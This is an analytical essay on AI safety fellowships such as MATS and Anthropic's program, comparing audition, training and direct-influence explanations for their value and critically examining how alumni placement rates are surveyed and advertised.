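# Placement records of AI safety fellowships and the audition model of safety research

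## What safety fellowships are and why their alumni records matter

An AI safety fellowship is a selective, fixed-term program in which a newcomer researches AI safety under a mentor. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. The full-time fellowships mostly last between ten weeks and five months and pay a stipend, and a fellow usually finishes with a paper, a post or a piece of software. The best known is MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London that counts 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 papers. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*, and this year's summer cohort has 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

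Safety fellowships advertise both the research that fellows produce and the jobs that alumni hold afterwards, but how the two connect is less clear. Under the audition model, the research matters mainly because employers use it to decide whom to hire, and only rarely because anyone uses the findings. Alumni records are the obvious place to look for evidence about this model, since they list where alumni went after the fellowship.

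### From application to job search

*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a first-person account on the forum LessWrong, describes one fellow's route into MATS (11.0 is MATS's number for the autumn 2026 cohort). The applicant had just graduated in mathematics and computer science from the University of Virginia, had written papers in mathematics and automated planning, and had no machine learning on their résumé. They held a place in a master's program in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon. The first form took about two hours. A week later, MATS asked the applicant to take two tests of roughly ninety minutes each, one of coding and one of research judgment, and to write essays for particular "streams". A stream is a research agenda led by one or more mentors, and applying to one is a little like applying to a PhD supervisor.

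The applicant wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams, eight of which rejected the applicant. The ninth, the OpenAI safety team's stream, held a 25-minute interview that began with a presentation on a paper the applicant had received the day before. The stream made an offer within days, although OpenAI's own fellowship had already rejected the applicant. The applicant gave up a place at Carnegie Mellon to accept.

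MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied to the cohort before that one, in summer 2026, and 126 (5.7 percent) received offers. A language model first screened out about a tenth of the applicants. The largest cut came next, when language models graded the remaining applications against fixed rubrics, leaving 804 people for the mentors to consider. In the empirical track, which covers hands-on experiments with AI models, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. The mentors ranked 189 of the 804, and the 63 who ranked too low for an offer went on a waiting list.

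A "newcomer" to safety research has often done other research before. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, describes some tangible research output as "for practical purposes a requirement" for getting in. Fellows are heavily filtered before the fellowship starts, which makes their later careers harder to interpret.

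Once the program starts, the fellow needs a project, and who chooses it varies a good deal between the streams that MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes. In the Anthropic stream, mentors from the company pitch projects in the first week. Fellows spend about a week trying some of them and then submit preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say on key milestones. In a stream on scheming (AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them), the mentors set the general direction. One biosecurity mentor leaves the choice largely to the fellow. This matters for anyone who later judges the fellow by the paper, because a good research question may have come from the mentor.

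The weeks that follow are much like a compressed start to a doctorate. Fellow and mentor typically meet for an hour a week and exchange messages in between. A research manager on the MATS staff also sees most fellows weekly to help with planning and stalled projects. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. The autumn 2026 program was ten weeks long, with an end date of December 4. The next one starts on January 19, 2027 and lasts twelve weeks. For that cohort, MATS offers $6,400 a month, up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, and housing, meals and travel.

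Many fellows then stay on for an extension, a further period of funded research that lasts six to twelve months at MATS. MATS told applicants in January 2026 that it decides on extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. About 75 percent of fellows continued, and extensions made up around 60 percent of all the time that fellows spent with MATS. Most fellows in the twelve-week program therefore stay for about nine to fifteen months. They also do much of their writing up in this later period. Fellows in the Anthropic stream often get further funding and mentorship to complete their project, usually as first or joint first author of a paper.

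There is no fixed hiring round at the end. According to MATS, people from the Anthropic stream often go on to Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrusted AI systems. Other alumni begin doctorates or start organizations. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the winter of 2022–23, now runs Apollo Research, a London organization that he thinks "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. Some alumni do not get the job they want straight away. In August 2026 MATS opened a residency of six to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year, intended partly for alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab" (a company building the most advanced models).

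### Other kinds of program

Several nonprofits run programs similar to MATS. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists LASR Labs in London, where small teams take a project from idea to publication in 13 weeks, and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, a five-month program for people moving into full-time safety work or founding organizations.

Other fellowships are run by employers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned its program as a six-month, full-time pilot for 10 to 15 people, each aiming to produce "a (co-)first authored research paper". The program now lasts four months, and Anthropic counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over a third of whom later joined the company. Entry is harder than at MATS. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide posted on LessWrong in May 2026, reports 32 participants from more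 than 2,000 applications for Anthropic's fall 2025 cohort. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, to support independent research and develop "the next generation of talent".

An employer that runs a fellowship can watch possible recruits work for months. A nonprofit's fellowship can give employers some of the same opportunity. MATS, for example, draws many of its mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its Anthropic stream assigns projects through the same kind of pitch that Anthropic uses for its own fellows.

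Part-time programs are larger and easier to enter. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs mentees with mentors remotely for three months and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. The *Roadmap* estimates that someone who applies to three to five projects has about a 20 percent chance of getting in. SPAR does not pay participants, but they can keep a job or continue a degree during the program. The *Roadmap* treats programs like this as a step toward the paid, full-time fellowships, which are easier to get into after a good first result.

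Policy fellows more often produce advice than experiments. GovAI, which researches how societies should govern AI, runs seasonal fellowships in Britain and Washington. Its fellows carry out a supervised research project and, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), build "their skills and professional profile". The fellows in the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) work on proposals such as better ways to evaluate advanced AI models for government use. The audience for such work is mostly in government and think tanks, so a policy fellow's paper may leave few of the traces that a technical paper does, such as citations or reused code.

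### What the paper is for

Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in the summer of 2023, mentored by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. She published a paper on steering Meta's language model Llama 2 by adding chosen values to its internal activity while it runs. The paper won an award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language technology. Panickssery joined Anthropic as a research scientist.

At least three models could explain why that paper mattered. On the direct-influence model, fellowship research matters mainly because other people use its findings, methods or tools, and MATS does list this line of work among the research agendas that its fellows helped to develop. On the training model, the paper mattered because writing it made Panickssery a better researcher, and she describes MATS as a great way to "rapidly upskill". On the audition model, the paper's main use was to show an employer what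 she could do. The fellowship, paper and job would come in the same order on all three models, so her career history alone is not enough to decide between them.

People who run or attend these programs give all three answers. For direct influence, Anthropic's best example is a fellow who devised a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) after seeing only a handful of attacks. The company calls that work a key component of the safeguards it put on models under ASL-3, a stricter tier of its safety policy. For training, Thomas Larsen, a MATS fellow in 2022, estimates that he learned alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. The organizers of SPAR come close to describing the audition model when they tell applicants that mentees and mentors produce work that "serves as a strong signal for future opportunities".

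The *Roadmap* is written for readers who want a full-time job in technical safety research, and it ranks what a fellow might produce by how much it helps them get one. From least to most helpful, the ranking lists a post or preprint, a conference paper, and a paper at a top conference, with extra credit for the first author. It doesn't consider whether anyone uses the result. MATS advises people to reconsider applying if they mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal". That advice is about motives, though, and a fellow who came purely for the research can still get hired because of that research.

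All three models can be partly true of the same paper. They differ on which effect accounts for most of the value, and they make different predictions about which fellows get hired and what happens to their findings.

### Placements and counterfactuals

A placement is the job, study or independent work that an alumnus is doing at a stated time after the program. Johannes Treutlein, for example, finished MATS in 2022, started a PhD at Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, so his placement depends on when it is recorded.

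A placement rate is the share of a stated group of alumni whose outcomes meet a stated definition of success. Suppose that of 100 alumni, 50 work at safety organizations, 15 are doing doctorates, 15 are still on extension funding and 20 have gone elsewhere. The rate is 50 percent if only jobs count, 80 percent if doctorates and extensions also count, and 59 percent if only jobs count and alumni on extensions are left out of the group. Real rates also depend on such choices. The 75 percent that MATS quotes to applicants for winter 2027, for example, covers only alumni who finished before 2026.

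Measuring what a program changed requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person, job or finding without the program or the paper. Even a careful placement rate doesn't show this. For the applicant who gave up Carnegie Mellon, the alternative is known. If that person joins a safety team in 2027, the placement will count in full toward MATS's record. But the applicant chose MATS as a faster way into the field than a master's degree, and might have entered it anyway a year or two later. Then the program's effect on this career would be the time saved, plus whatever the fellow learned at MATS that the master's would not have taught.

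### What depends on the answer

How funders should judge their spending depends on which model they accept. For summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, or about $3.2 million for 120 people before housing, food and staff. Under the direct-influence model, a funder should judge that spending by the papers and who uses them, so a fellow who published a widely used tool and then left the field would be a success. Under the audition model, the funder should look at the people. A paper that nobody cites may still have been useful if it helped an employer identify a strong researcher, but the funder should then ask whether a two-week work test would have done the same for much less money. Under the training model, the funder should look at how much the fellows improved, which a list of their employers does not measure.

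The answer also bears on what safety research outside the AI companies is for. If companies and governments regularly adopt what fellows find, independent programs supply methods, and funding more of them adds to what the field knows. If the audition model is right, the programs mainly supply staff, and most of their benefit has to come from what alumni do after they are hired. Someone who doubts that safety teams inside the companies make AI much safer could then see little reason to fund even a program with an excellent placement record.

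## What the audition model claims and what would count against it

The audition model is easier to test as an argument with separate steps. "Audition model" is a label of convenience and not an established name, and people who hold parts of the view seldom set out all of it. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many fellows get jobs in AI safety.
2. The research they did as fellows helped them get those jobs.
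3. It helped by showing employers ability that the fellows already had, and did little to create that ability.
4. Few people use the findings.
5. So the research matters mainly as a hiring signal.

Placement records bear directly only on premise 1. A typical record holds a name, an employer and perhaps a date. Testing premise 2 requires knowing how the employer chose the fellow, and testing premise 3 requires some measure of what the fellow could do before and after the program. Premise 4 is about the readers of papers, who don't appear in alumni data. A program could place all its fellows even if premises 2, 3 and 4 were false. Even premise 1 depends on which jobs count. MATS found that about 75 percent of the fellows on its spring 2024 extension published something, but it found no clear case of anyone who had aimed for a frontier lab and joined one.

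Showing that a fellow published a paper and then got a job is not enough to establish Premise 2. In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed 72 alumni, of whom 78 percent were doing alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and 68 percent had published some. So at least 10 percent were doing it without having published any. This does not prove that employers hire fellows who have no paper, because 29 percent of respondents were independent researchers, who had no employer to convince and could account for the whole 10-point gap.

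The audition and training models differ on premise 3. When MATS asked the same alumni how the program had helped them in hiring rounds, 49 percent said it had increased their skills and 38 percent said it had given them "legible career capital" (achievements an employer can easily see and judge). One alumnus credited both the skills and a workshop paper for a job in alignment. Such answers don't refute the audition model, which allows for some learning, but they make it harder to tell which effect was the main one.

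The conclusion does not follow without premise 4. Suppose a paper gets its author a job, and a company then builds the method into its safeguards, as Anthropic did with one fellow's work on jailbreaks. Premises 1 to 3 could all be true in that case, but the hiring would still be a side benefit.

It is also unclear whether Premise 4 is about the typical paper or all the papers together. If 49 papers out of 50 go unread and the fiftieth changes how companies test their models, few people use the typical finding, but the findings as a whole may be worth a great deal. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who reviewed the summer 2023 program for MATS, expected a similarly lopsided distribution among people, with most of the program's impact coming from its most promising fellows. Papers may well follow the same pattern. The audition model therefore needs the stronger premise that all the uses of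 fellows' findings are worth less in total than the better hiring.

Some people hold a strong form of premise 4. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* is a 2026 post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of MATS and similar programs. A commenter on the post writes that very little of the impact of people in AI safety is "downstream of their research". The commenter thinks most of it comes from helping people understand AI and what is at stake, and doesn't defend fellowships as auditions. Someone replying in the same thread calls it a plus if recent recruitment produces few new lab employees. Someone who thinks that the findings go unused and that the jobs do no good should conclude that the research hardly matters, which is a different conclusion from 5.

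### Signalling and human capital

The economic theory behind premise 3 comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). It considers an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, and who may not find out until some time after hiring. The employer therefore has to rely on visible characteristics. Spence calls those outside the applicant's control, such as age, "indices", and those the applicant can acquire at a cost, such as education, "signals". The cost includes time and mental strain as well as money. This matters for fellowships because fellows receive a stipend, and what they give up is mainly time and other options.

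An employer can use a signal to tell applicants apart only if the more productive ones can send it more easily. Otherwise, applicants facing the same rewards would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Spence illustrates this with two groups of workers whom the employer cannot tell apart. Workers in the first group produce 1 unit of value for the employer, and workers in the second produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs a worker in the first group *y* and a worker in the second only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else, so a worker who gets no education ends up with 1. A less productive worker who reaches the threshold ends up with 2 − *y\**, which is less than 1 if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker who reaches it ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below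 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, therefore, only the more productive workers get the education. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct, although the education did not make them more productive.

A research paper can play the same role as education in Spence's account. If a strong fellow can finish a good paper in four months and a weaker one would need a year, an employer learns something from the finished paper even if nobody cares about the topic. The fellow needn't intend it as a signal, since on Spence's account people only have to respond to what employers reward. But the signal depends on the difference in time, which disappears if mentors give every fellow a well-chosen question and working code. AI tools might also shrink the difference by making papers easier for everyone to produce, or they might widen it. In late 2025 MATS interviewed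 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and its report describes experienced engineers correcting the bad code that AI tools write, while junior engineers often accept it.

Fellows may also do more signalling than anyone needs. In Spence's example, a threshold of 1.1 sorts the workers as well as one of 1.9. If employers came to expect two conference papers where one used to be enough, fellows might do twice the work and tell employers nothing new.

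The rival account is human capital theory, which holds that education pays because it makes people more productive. *Signaling*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts this with Spence's model, in which education has no effect on productivity. Spence made that assumption to isolate the effect of signaling, and he later relaxed it. In his chapter *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, productivity can depend on both a worker's education and the group the worker belongs to, and different assumptions about that relationship give different models.

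A fellowship could easily both reveal differences in ability and create them. Suppose an employer gets 2 units of value from a typical alumnus and 1 from a typical applicant who did no fellowship. If the alumnus would have produced 1.8 without the program, the program mostly revealed an existing difference, but if the figure would have been 1.1, the program created most of the difference. The employer, job title and salary could be the same in both cases, and so the placement record would be too.

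Even an accurate signal may do no good overall. Suppose Spence's two groups are equal in size. Without any signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With a threshold of 1.5, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive get 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them with 1.25. Both groups are worse off, and the employer gets the same total output as before. Autor (2016), in lecture notes for an MIT course, draws the general lesson that people can have good private reasons to reveal information whose social value doesn't cover its cost.

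Safety hiring probably differs from Spence's example in a way that helps the audition model. Spence's employer hires everyone, but safety organizations have few posts and few senior people to supervise new staff, so choosing the stronger of two candidates can change what work gets done. The audition model depends on something like this, because otherwise the research would benefit only the fellow who got the job.

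### Four signals that employers might be using

An employer who responds to "the research" might be responding to the paper, the fellow's admission to the program, a reference from the mentor, or work the employer saw firsthand.

Fellows are admitted before they do any of the fellowship's research. MATS rejects so many applicants that an employer might treat a place there much like a degree from a selective university. If fellows are hired because they were admitted, premise 2 is false, and employers could save time by recruiting from the list of acceptances.

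However, admission looks like a rough guide to ability. MATS (2026) found that application data explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later evaluations, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them. But mentors evaluate only the people who got in, and differences within such a heavily filtered group are hard to predict from the criteria used to select it. The applications might do better at telling fellows from the average rejected applicant.

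The paper has the advantage that a stranger can inspect it, but it is better evidence about the result than about its author, because the mentor may have chosen the question and co-authors may have run many of the experiments. Mentors don't seem to think the ability to write one is enough to get a job. In winter 2023–24, according to MATS, mentors judged that 77 percent of 56 fellows could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41 percent could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team. But Rocket and colleagues report that three-quarters of the summer 2023 cohort still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment when they finished the program.

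A mentor's reference can cover what the paper leaves out, such as how much help the fellow needed or how they reacted when an experiment failed. The people MATS interviewed gave such a reference more weight than publications if it came from a colleague they trusted. But a reference may contain less information than it appears to, because MATS found that mentors' ratings of fellows on several separate qualities mostly rose and fell together, with a single overall impression accounting for 60 to 70 percent of the variation.

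Employers that host fellows or supply their mentors can judge them firsthand. Adam Kaufman did MATS at Redwood Research and has worked there since. He says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the opportunity to intern at Redwood was necessary for him to take a full-time job there. Anthropic advertises for fellows who "would be interested in a full-time role" at the company.

Being watched by a possible employer or referee can also make a fellow's training worse. Rocket and colleagues note that fellows may avoid telling mentors about their problems, because mentors decide who progresses. MATS therefore kept its support staff's conversations with fellows separate from evaluation. A fellow who hides a weakness to get a good reference is less likely to get help with it.

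Alumni surveys don't separate these signals well. Of the 123 alumni who answered a MATS survey in the third quarter of 2025, 32 said the program had helped them by increasing their skill, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a reference from their mentor. MATS wrote in its summary that alumni named skills less often than networks and credentials, but this is true only if one adds the other categories together, since skill was the most common single answer. "A stronger résumé" could also refer to either the paper or the name of the program, which have very different implications for premise 2.

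### Two thought experiments

If a fellow's paper appeared anonymously and no employer ever hired anyone because of it, readers could still run the code and build on the result. For instance, when fellows at Anthropic released tools for tracing the internal steps of a language model, other researchers could have used them just as well without knowing who wrote them. The fellow would still have learned from the project, but employers could not use the paper to judge the fellow. The project would keep nearly all of its value if the direct-influence model is right, most of it if the training model is right and the fellow finds somewhere to use the new skills, and very little if the audition model is right.

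If the fellow did the same work but published nothing, and got a job because the mentor vouched for them, the employer would have most of the information it wanted and the fellow would have had the same training, but outsiders would never see the findings. (The mentor's team might still use them, so this is a weaker test when the mentor works at an AI company.) Someone who believes the audition model should think this outcome is almost as good as the real one, while someone who believes in direct influence should think the program wasted the months of research it paid for.

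Both cases keep the value of the training. The anonymous paper also keeps the value of the findings to their users, while the unpublished project keeps the value of the better hiring. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the findings or the better hiring is worth more. Anyone who prefers the unpublished project is siding with the audition model against the direct-influence model, but has not yet taken a position on the value of training. That would take a further case, in which the fellow publishes nothing and gets no reference, so that only the training is left.

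Adding the three values is a simplification. A method that other teams already use may impress an employer more than one that nobody has tried, in which case *U* and *H* rise together. There may then be no good way to divide the paper's value between them.

Something close to the unpublished project already exists as a proposal. Some organizations told MATS that they would like four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. MATS describes the value of such a trial as "purely identification". The interviews also give a reason for longer programs, since three months can be too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. So someone could accept the audition model and still want fellows to do a long project, with the findings as a by-product.

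### Where researchers, program staff and funders stand

MATS's report on these interviews comes close to stating the audition view. It says fellowships matter for hiring partly because they give employers "extended observation periods". But it also mentions the chance to grow in research taste, speed and independence, which belongs to the training model, and it doesn't argue that the findings go unused. Program staff state premises 1 and 2 fairly often in their writing, and premise 4 much less often.

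Some employers and alumni support the training view. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that several leaders of safety organizations named the same programs when giving advice on how to build skills. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says that a grant and the GovAI fellowship made him a useful contributor much faster, but that he would probably have entered the field anyway. His account is compatible with a large training effect and a small effect on where he ended up.

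Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, is closer to the direct-influence view. He credits MATS with helping to produce a huge amount of safety research "that I'm happy exists". Anthropic gave a similar reason for starting its own fellowship, saying that earlier collaborations with outsiders had sped up progress on its safety priorities. Both value the research itself, though neither statement shows how many people use it.

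In a 2025 advertisement for someone to lead the program, Anthropic wrote that its fellowship and similar programs had recently led to most of its Alignment Science team's papers and most of the team's new hires. The team was getting research and recruits from the same projects, and nothing in the advertisement indicates which it valued more.

Funders often argue from people's whole careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* sets out what it calls the multiplier argument, that someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field can almost double their own lifetime impact. The author's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The argument doesn't depend on fellows' papers, but it also doesn't address whether a fellowship finds able people, trains them or persuades them to change careers. Fellowships may work by persuasion, which none of the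 three models covers because they are all about what the research does.

Marius Hobbhahn's story is also hard to count for or against the audition model. He says that MATS gave him time to develop an agenda and run experiments, and that he found early members of Apollo Research there. His research mattered a good deal, but as groundwork for a new organization rather than as a way to impress an employer. He did need funders, though, and they may have judged his work much as an employer would.

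### What each model predicts

An asterisk marks a prediction that two or more of the models share.

| | Audition model | Direct-influence model | Training model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Destinations** | Many safety jobs*, especially with employers who know the mentor or saw the work | No particular destination; an alumnus who leaves the field can still be a success | Many safety jobs*, including with employers who know neither the mentor nor the paper |
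| **Order of paper and job** | The employer learns about the work before making an offer; publication may come later* | No fixed order; publication may come later*, and use later still | The fellow learns before getting an offer; publication may come later* or never |
| **Employers' stated reasons** | Praise for the fellow's skill*, with the project as evidence of it | Interest in the method or result itself | Praise for the fellow's skill*, with signs that it grew during the program |
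| **Use by strangers** | Rare*, and worth little in total | Common, or rare but very valuable | Possibly rare*; the model makes no claim about it |

Where alumni work is the least useful evidence for distinguishing the three models, since all three are consistent with a long list of alumni at safety organizations. The timing of job offers is a little more useful. An offer made before the fellow has any results to show would count against the idea that employers are responding to the fellow's paper, although admission to the program could still explain the offer.

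Employers' reasons for making offers are more relevant evidence, but they are hard to interpret. A hiring manager who calls a paper impressive might mean that it revealed talent, that the fellow had learned a lot, or that the team wanted the method. A more informative question would be whether the manager would have made the same offer if the fellow had done equally good work on a question that didn't interest the team.

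It would count against premise 3 if fellows did much better on comparable research tasks at the end of a program than at the start, and if employers preferred the ones who had improved. The existing evidence is much weaker than that. Fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort rated their own gains between 1.25 and 1.93 points out of 10, with the smallest in working out how their research would reduce risk and the largest in breadth of knowledge. These ratings slightly support the training model, but people are poor judges of their own progress, and nobody asked a comparison group how much it had learned over the same months.

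The best test between the audition and direct-influence models is whether people with no tie to the fellow, the mentor or the program use the findings, because the models' predictions about this conflict. Citations from mentors are weaker evidence, since a mentor who cites a former fellow may just be helping a friend's career. A defender of the audition model should also say in advance how much use would count against it. Otherwise, they can protect the claim that few people use the findings by dismissing any widely used paper as an exception.

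## How placement data are gathered and who is missing from them

Premise 1 of the audition model is that many fellows get jobs in AI safety. Programs publish placement rates as high as 90 percent, but the rates are hard to compare, and most are hard to verify. Programs collect the data by surveying alumni or looking them up online, and both methods tend to miss people who have left the field.

### Alumni surveys

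The best-documented survey is MATS's from 2024, which found that 78 percent of 72 alumni were doing alignment research. MATS sent it to alumni of its first four programs, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 46 percent replied. Respondents chose a description of their current work from a list. The 78 percent combines those working or interning on alignment or control with those doing alignment research independently.

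A response rate of 46 percent means MATS asked about 157 people and about 85 did not answer. Of the 72 who did, 56 said they were doing alignment work. If *q* is the proportion of the other 85 who were doing alignment work, the share for the whole group is (56 + 85*q*)/157.

| Non-respondents doing alignment work (*q*) | True share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 63% |
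| 78%, the same as respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

If the respondents described their own work correctly, between 36 and 90 percent of all alumni were doing alignment work. Quoting 78 percent as the rate for all alumni assumes that non-respondents did alignment work at the same rate as respondents. A safer claim is that most of the 157 were doing alignment work. That requires only 23 of the 85 non-respondents (27 percent) to have been doing it, and it would be surprising if fewer were.

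But this depends on counting independent research. Only 35 respondents said they were working or interning on alignment or control, so between 22 and 76 percent of all alumni were in that narrower category. For it to include a majority of alumni, 44 of the 85 non-respondents (52 percent) would have to be in it, a slightly higher rate than among the people who replied. So the survey supports the claim that most early MATS alumni kept doing alignment research in some form, but not that most of them had jobs in it.

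The non-respondents probably did worse on average than the respondents. An alumnus who has gone back to ordinary software work has little reason to fill in a form about alignment, and may not enjoy doing so. The bias could also run the other way. Someone in a demanding new job may be too busy to respond, while an independent researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to stay in touch. Some dissatisfied alumni did reply, including one who called the overall experience "slightly negative" and said it had slowed their involvement in the field.

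A common way to learn about non-respondents is to compare people who answered promptly with people who answered late, on the theory that late respondents resemble those who never answer. MATS could have tried this, because several alumni first completed the form in September 2024 or later, too late for the main figures. Two of them were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful, not necessarily safer), compared with only one of the 72 earlier respondents. MATS argues that adding just those two would misrepresent the group. This is fair, because the other late respondents would have to be added as well, but MATS does not say what the others were doing.

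MATS had already corrected the share working on capabilities once, from 7 percent (five people) to 1.4 percent (one person). Two of the five had not completed the program during the period the survey covered, and two were the late respondents. With so few people, deciding whom to count can change a rate fivefold.

MATS also followed up with the 36 fellows on its spring 2024 extension, about five months after it ended. Eighteen replied, of whom 11 (61 percent) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had not found employment. The share of all 36 working full-time on safety could be anywhere from 31 percent, if none of the nonrespondents were, to 81 percent, if all of them were.

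The 61 percent is well below the other survey's 78 percent, even though MATS had selected these fellows twice, accepting 36 of the 50 who applied for the extension. They had had less time to find work than most of the alumni in the other survey, and "full-time on AI safety" may be a stricter test than picking a category from a list. The difference could also be partly chance, since each of the 18 respondents moves the rate by more than five points. The follow-up does have an advantage over the larger survey, because MATS asked everyone at about the same point after finishing. MATS also published the number without work and called those cases a partial failure of its support for departing fellows.

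The newest survey is larger but less reliable. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni replied, and MATS analyzed the 106 whose latest cohort it could match to application data. MATS gives no response rate, but if the survey went to most of the 446 fellows it counted a few months later, a little over a quarter answered. If 80 percent of the 123 worked in safety, the share among all 446 could be anywhere from 22 to 94 percent, depending on what the others were doing. MATS warns that the respondents are "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and advises treating the results as an upper bound on its impact.

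The results from 2025 also contradict one another. MATS's written summary says that 50 to 80 percent or more of respondents, depending on the cohort, work at a safety nonprofit or company. Its table of the same data lists between 83 and 100 percent of each cohort at a safety organization, or 101 of the 106 people (about 95 percent). The table also lists 86 of the 106 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 people would have to be in both categories. They could be if a safety team inside a lab counts as a safety organization, but then four in five respondents would have joined one of a handful of companies, although the spring 2024 extension had produced no clear success of that kind. An error in coding the answers seems more likely, and it would be better not to use the 95 percent figure until MATS explains the discrepancy.

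Many respondents had taken part too recently to have a meaningful placement. Thirty-three of the 106 came from the summer 2025 program or its extension, so when the survey went out they were still fellows or had only just finished the main program. The table lists all 15 from the main program as being at a safety organization, but some of them may have named MATS or their mentor's organization as their employer.

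### Public profiles

Looking up fellows' profiles, unlike surveying them, doesn't depend on their replying. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the largest public exercise of this kind, Christopher Clay went through 647 profiles of fellows from MATS, GovAI and seven other fellowships by hand. He estimated that around 80 percent of the fellows were still working in AI safety.

Clay produced this estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who worked in AI safety. When a reader asked for his definition, Clay said he had no formal one and was "eyeballing it a bit". Two readers were surprised that the share was so high, and Clay pointed out that MATS reported a similar one. Both figures could still be too high, especially if both methods tend to miss the same people.

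Clay could find only alumni who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. His dataset includes 218 people from MATS, about half of the 446 fellows that the organization counted at the start of 2026. Some cohorts may have come after he collected the data, but he must still have missed many people. Alumni who have left the field are probably overrepresented among those he missed, since someone who has moved into banking is more likely to leave a three-month fellowship off their profile than someone applying for safety jobs.

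Some of the profiles also belong to current participants rather than alumni. These people are working on AI safety but have not yet been placed anywhere. Clay doesn't say how many there were. If they made up 10 percent of the profiles and he counted all of them as working in safety, the rate among alumni would be about 78 percent instead of 80. That correction is small, but it could be large for a program that has just doubled in size.

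A profile does not always show what someone works on. A "research engineer" at Google could be building safety tests or making a search product faster, and people often forget to update their profiles when they change jobs. A survey is better for this because alumni know what they currently work on.

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, tracked participants in its 2022 alignment course by looking up their websites, posts and LinkedIn profiles and by sending out a survey in January 2024. Of 342 people it had offered a place, 123 (36 percent) were working more or less full-time on AI safety. BlueDot also judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when it accepted them.

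BlueDot's program was a course, not a fellowship, so the rate is weak evidence about programs like MATS, but a fellowship could easily copy the method. The denominator includes everyone who received an offer, whether or not they finished the course or answered the survey. BlueDot also counted the people who were already in the field at the start, so it doesn't treat them as new recruits. The remaining errors may well make the rate too low, because anyone who ignored the survey and left no trace online would presumably count as not working in safety.

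### Rates in advertisements

Applicants and donors are most likely to see a placement rate in an advertisement, where there is little room to explain it. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS wrote that it had "accelerated 446 fellows" and that about 80 percent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. In another announcement of the same program, MATS limited the 80 percent to alumni who graduated before 2025. Because that group is smaller than 446, the two figures don't show that MATS put about 357 people (80 percent of 446) into the field.

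The limit is reasonable because many of the 2025 fellows would still have been on extensions. But the shorter version omits the limit, and neither announcement explains how MATS knows where its alumni work. The figure may not come from a survey. When MATS published its 2024 survey, it said it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey data were incomplete and the information was usually public.

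The rate that MATS quotes for winter 2027 could have dropped to 75 percent without older alumni leaving the field. The newer rate includes people who finished in 2025. If they make up a third of the group and the rate for everyone else is still 80 percent, then the rate for the 2025 graduates is 65 percent, perhaps only because they have had less time to find a job.

LASR Labs advertises the highest rate, telling applicants that 90 percent of alumni from previous cohorts "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". It does not give the number of alumni or the date of the count, or define the phrase. An alumnus who spent six months at Apollo Research and then left for a trading firm has "gone on to work" in AI safety, but would not count under MATS's wording, which is that its alumni "now work" in it. LASR's rate could therefore stay at 90 percent for years while alumni left the field.

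Talos, a policy fellowship, wrote in an appeal for donations that 70 percent of its alumni, or 58 of 83, had been placed. Giving both numbers is more useful than giving only the percentage, because readers can see how much each person affects the rate. If five of the 58 placements were doubtful, excluding them would lower the rate to 64 percent. Readers can also compare the total with other counts. Clay found 62 people from Talos on LinkedIn, so if the two counts are from around the same time, his method missed perhaps a quarter of the alumni.

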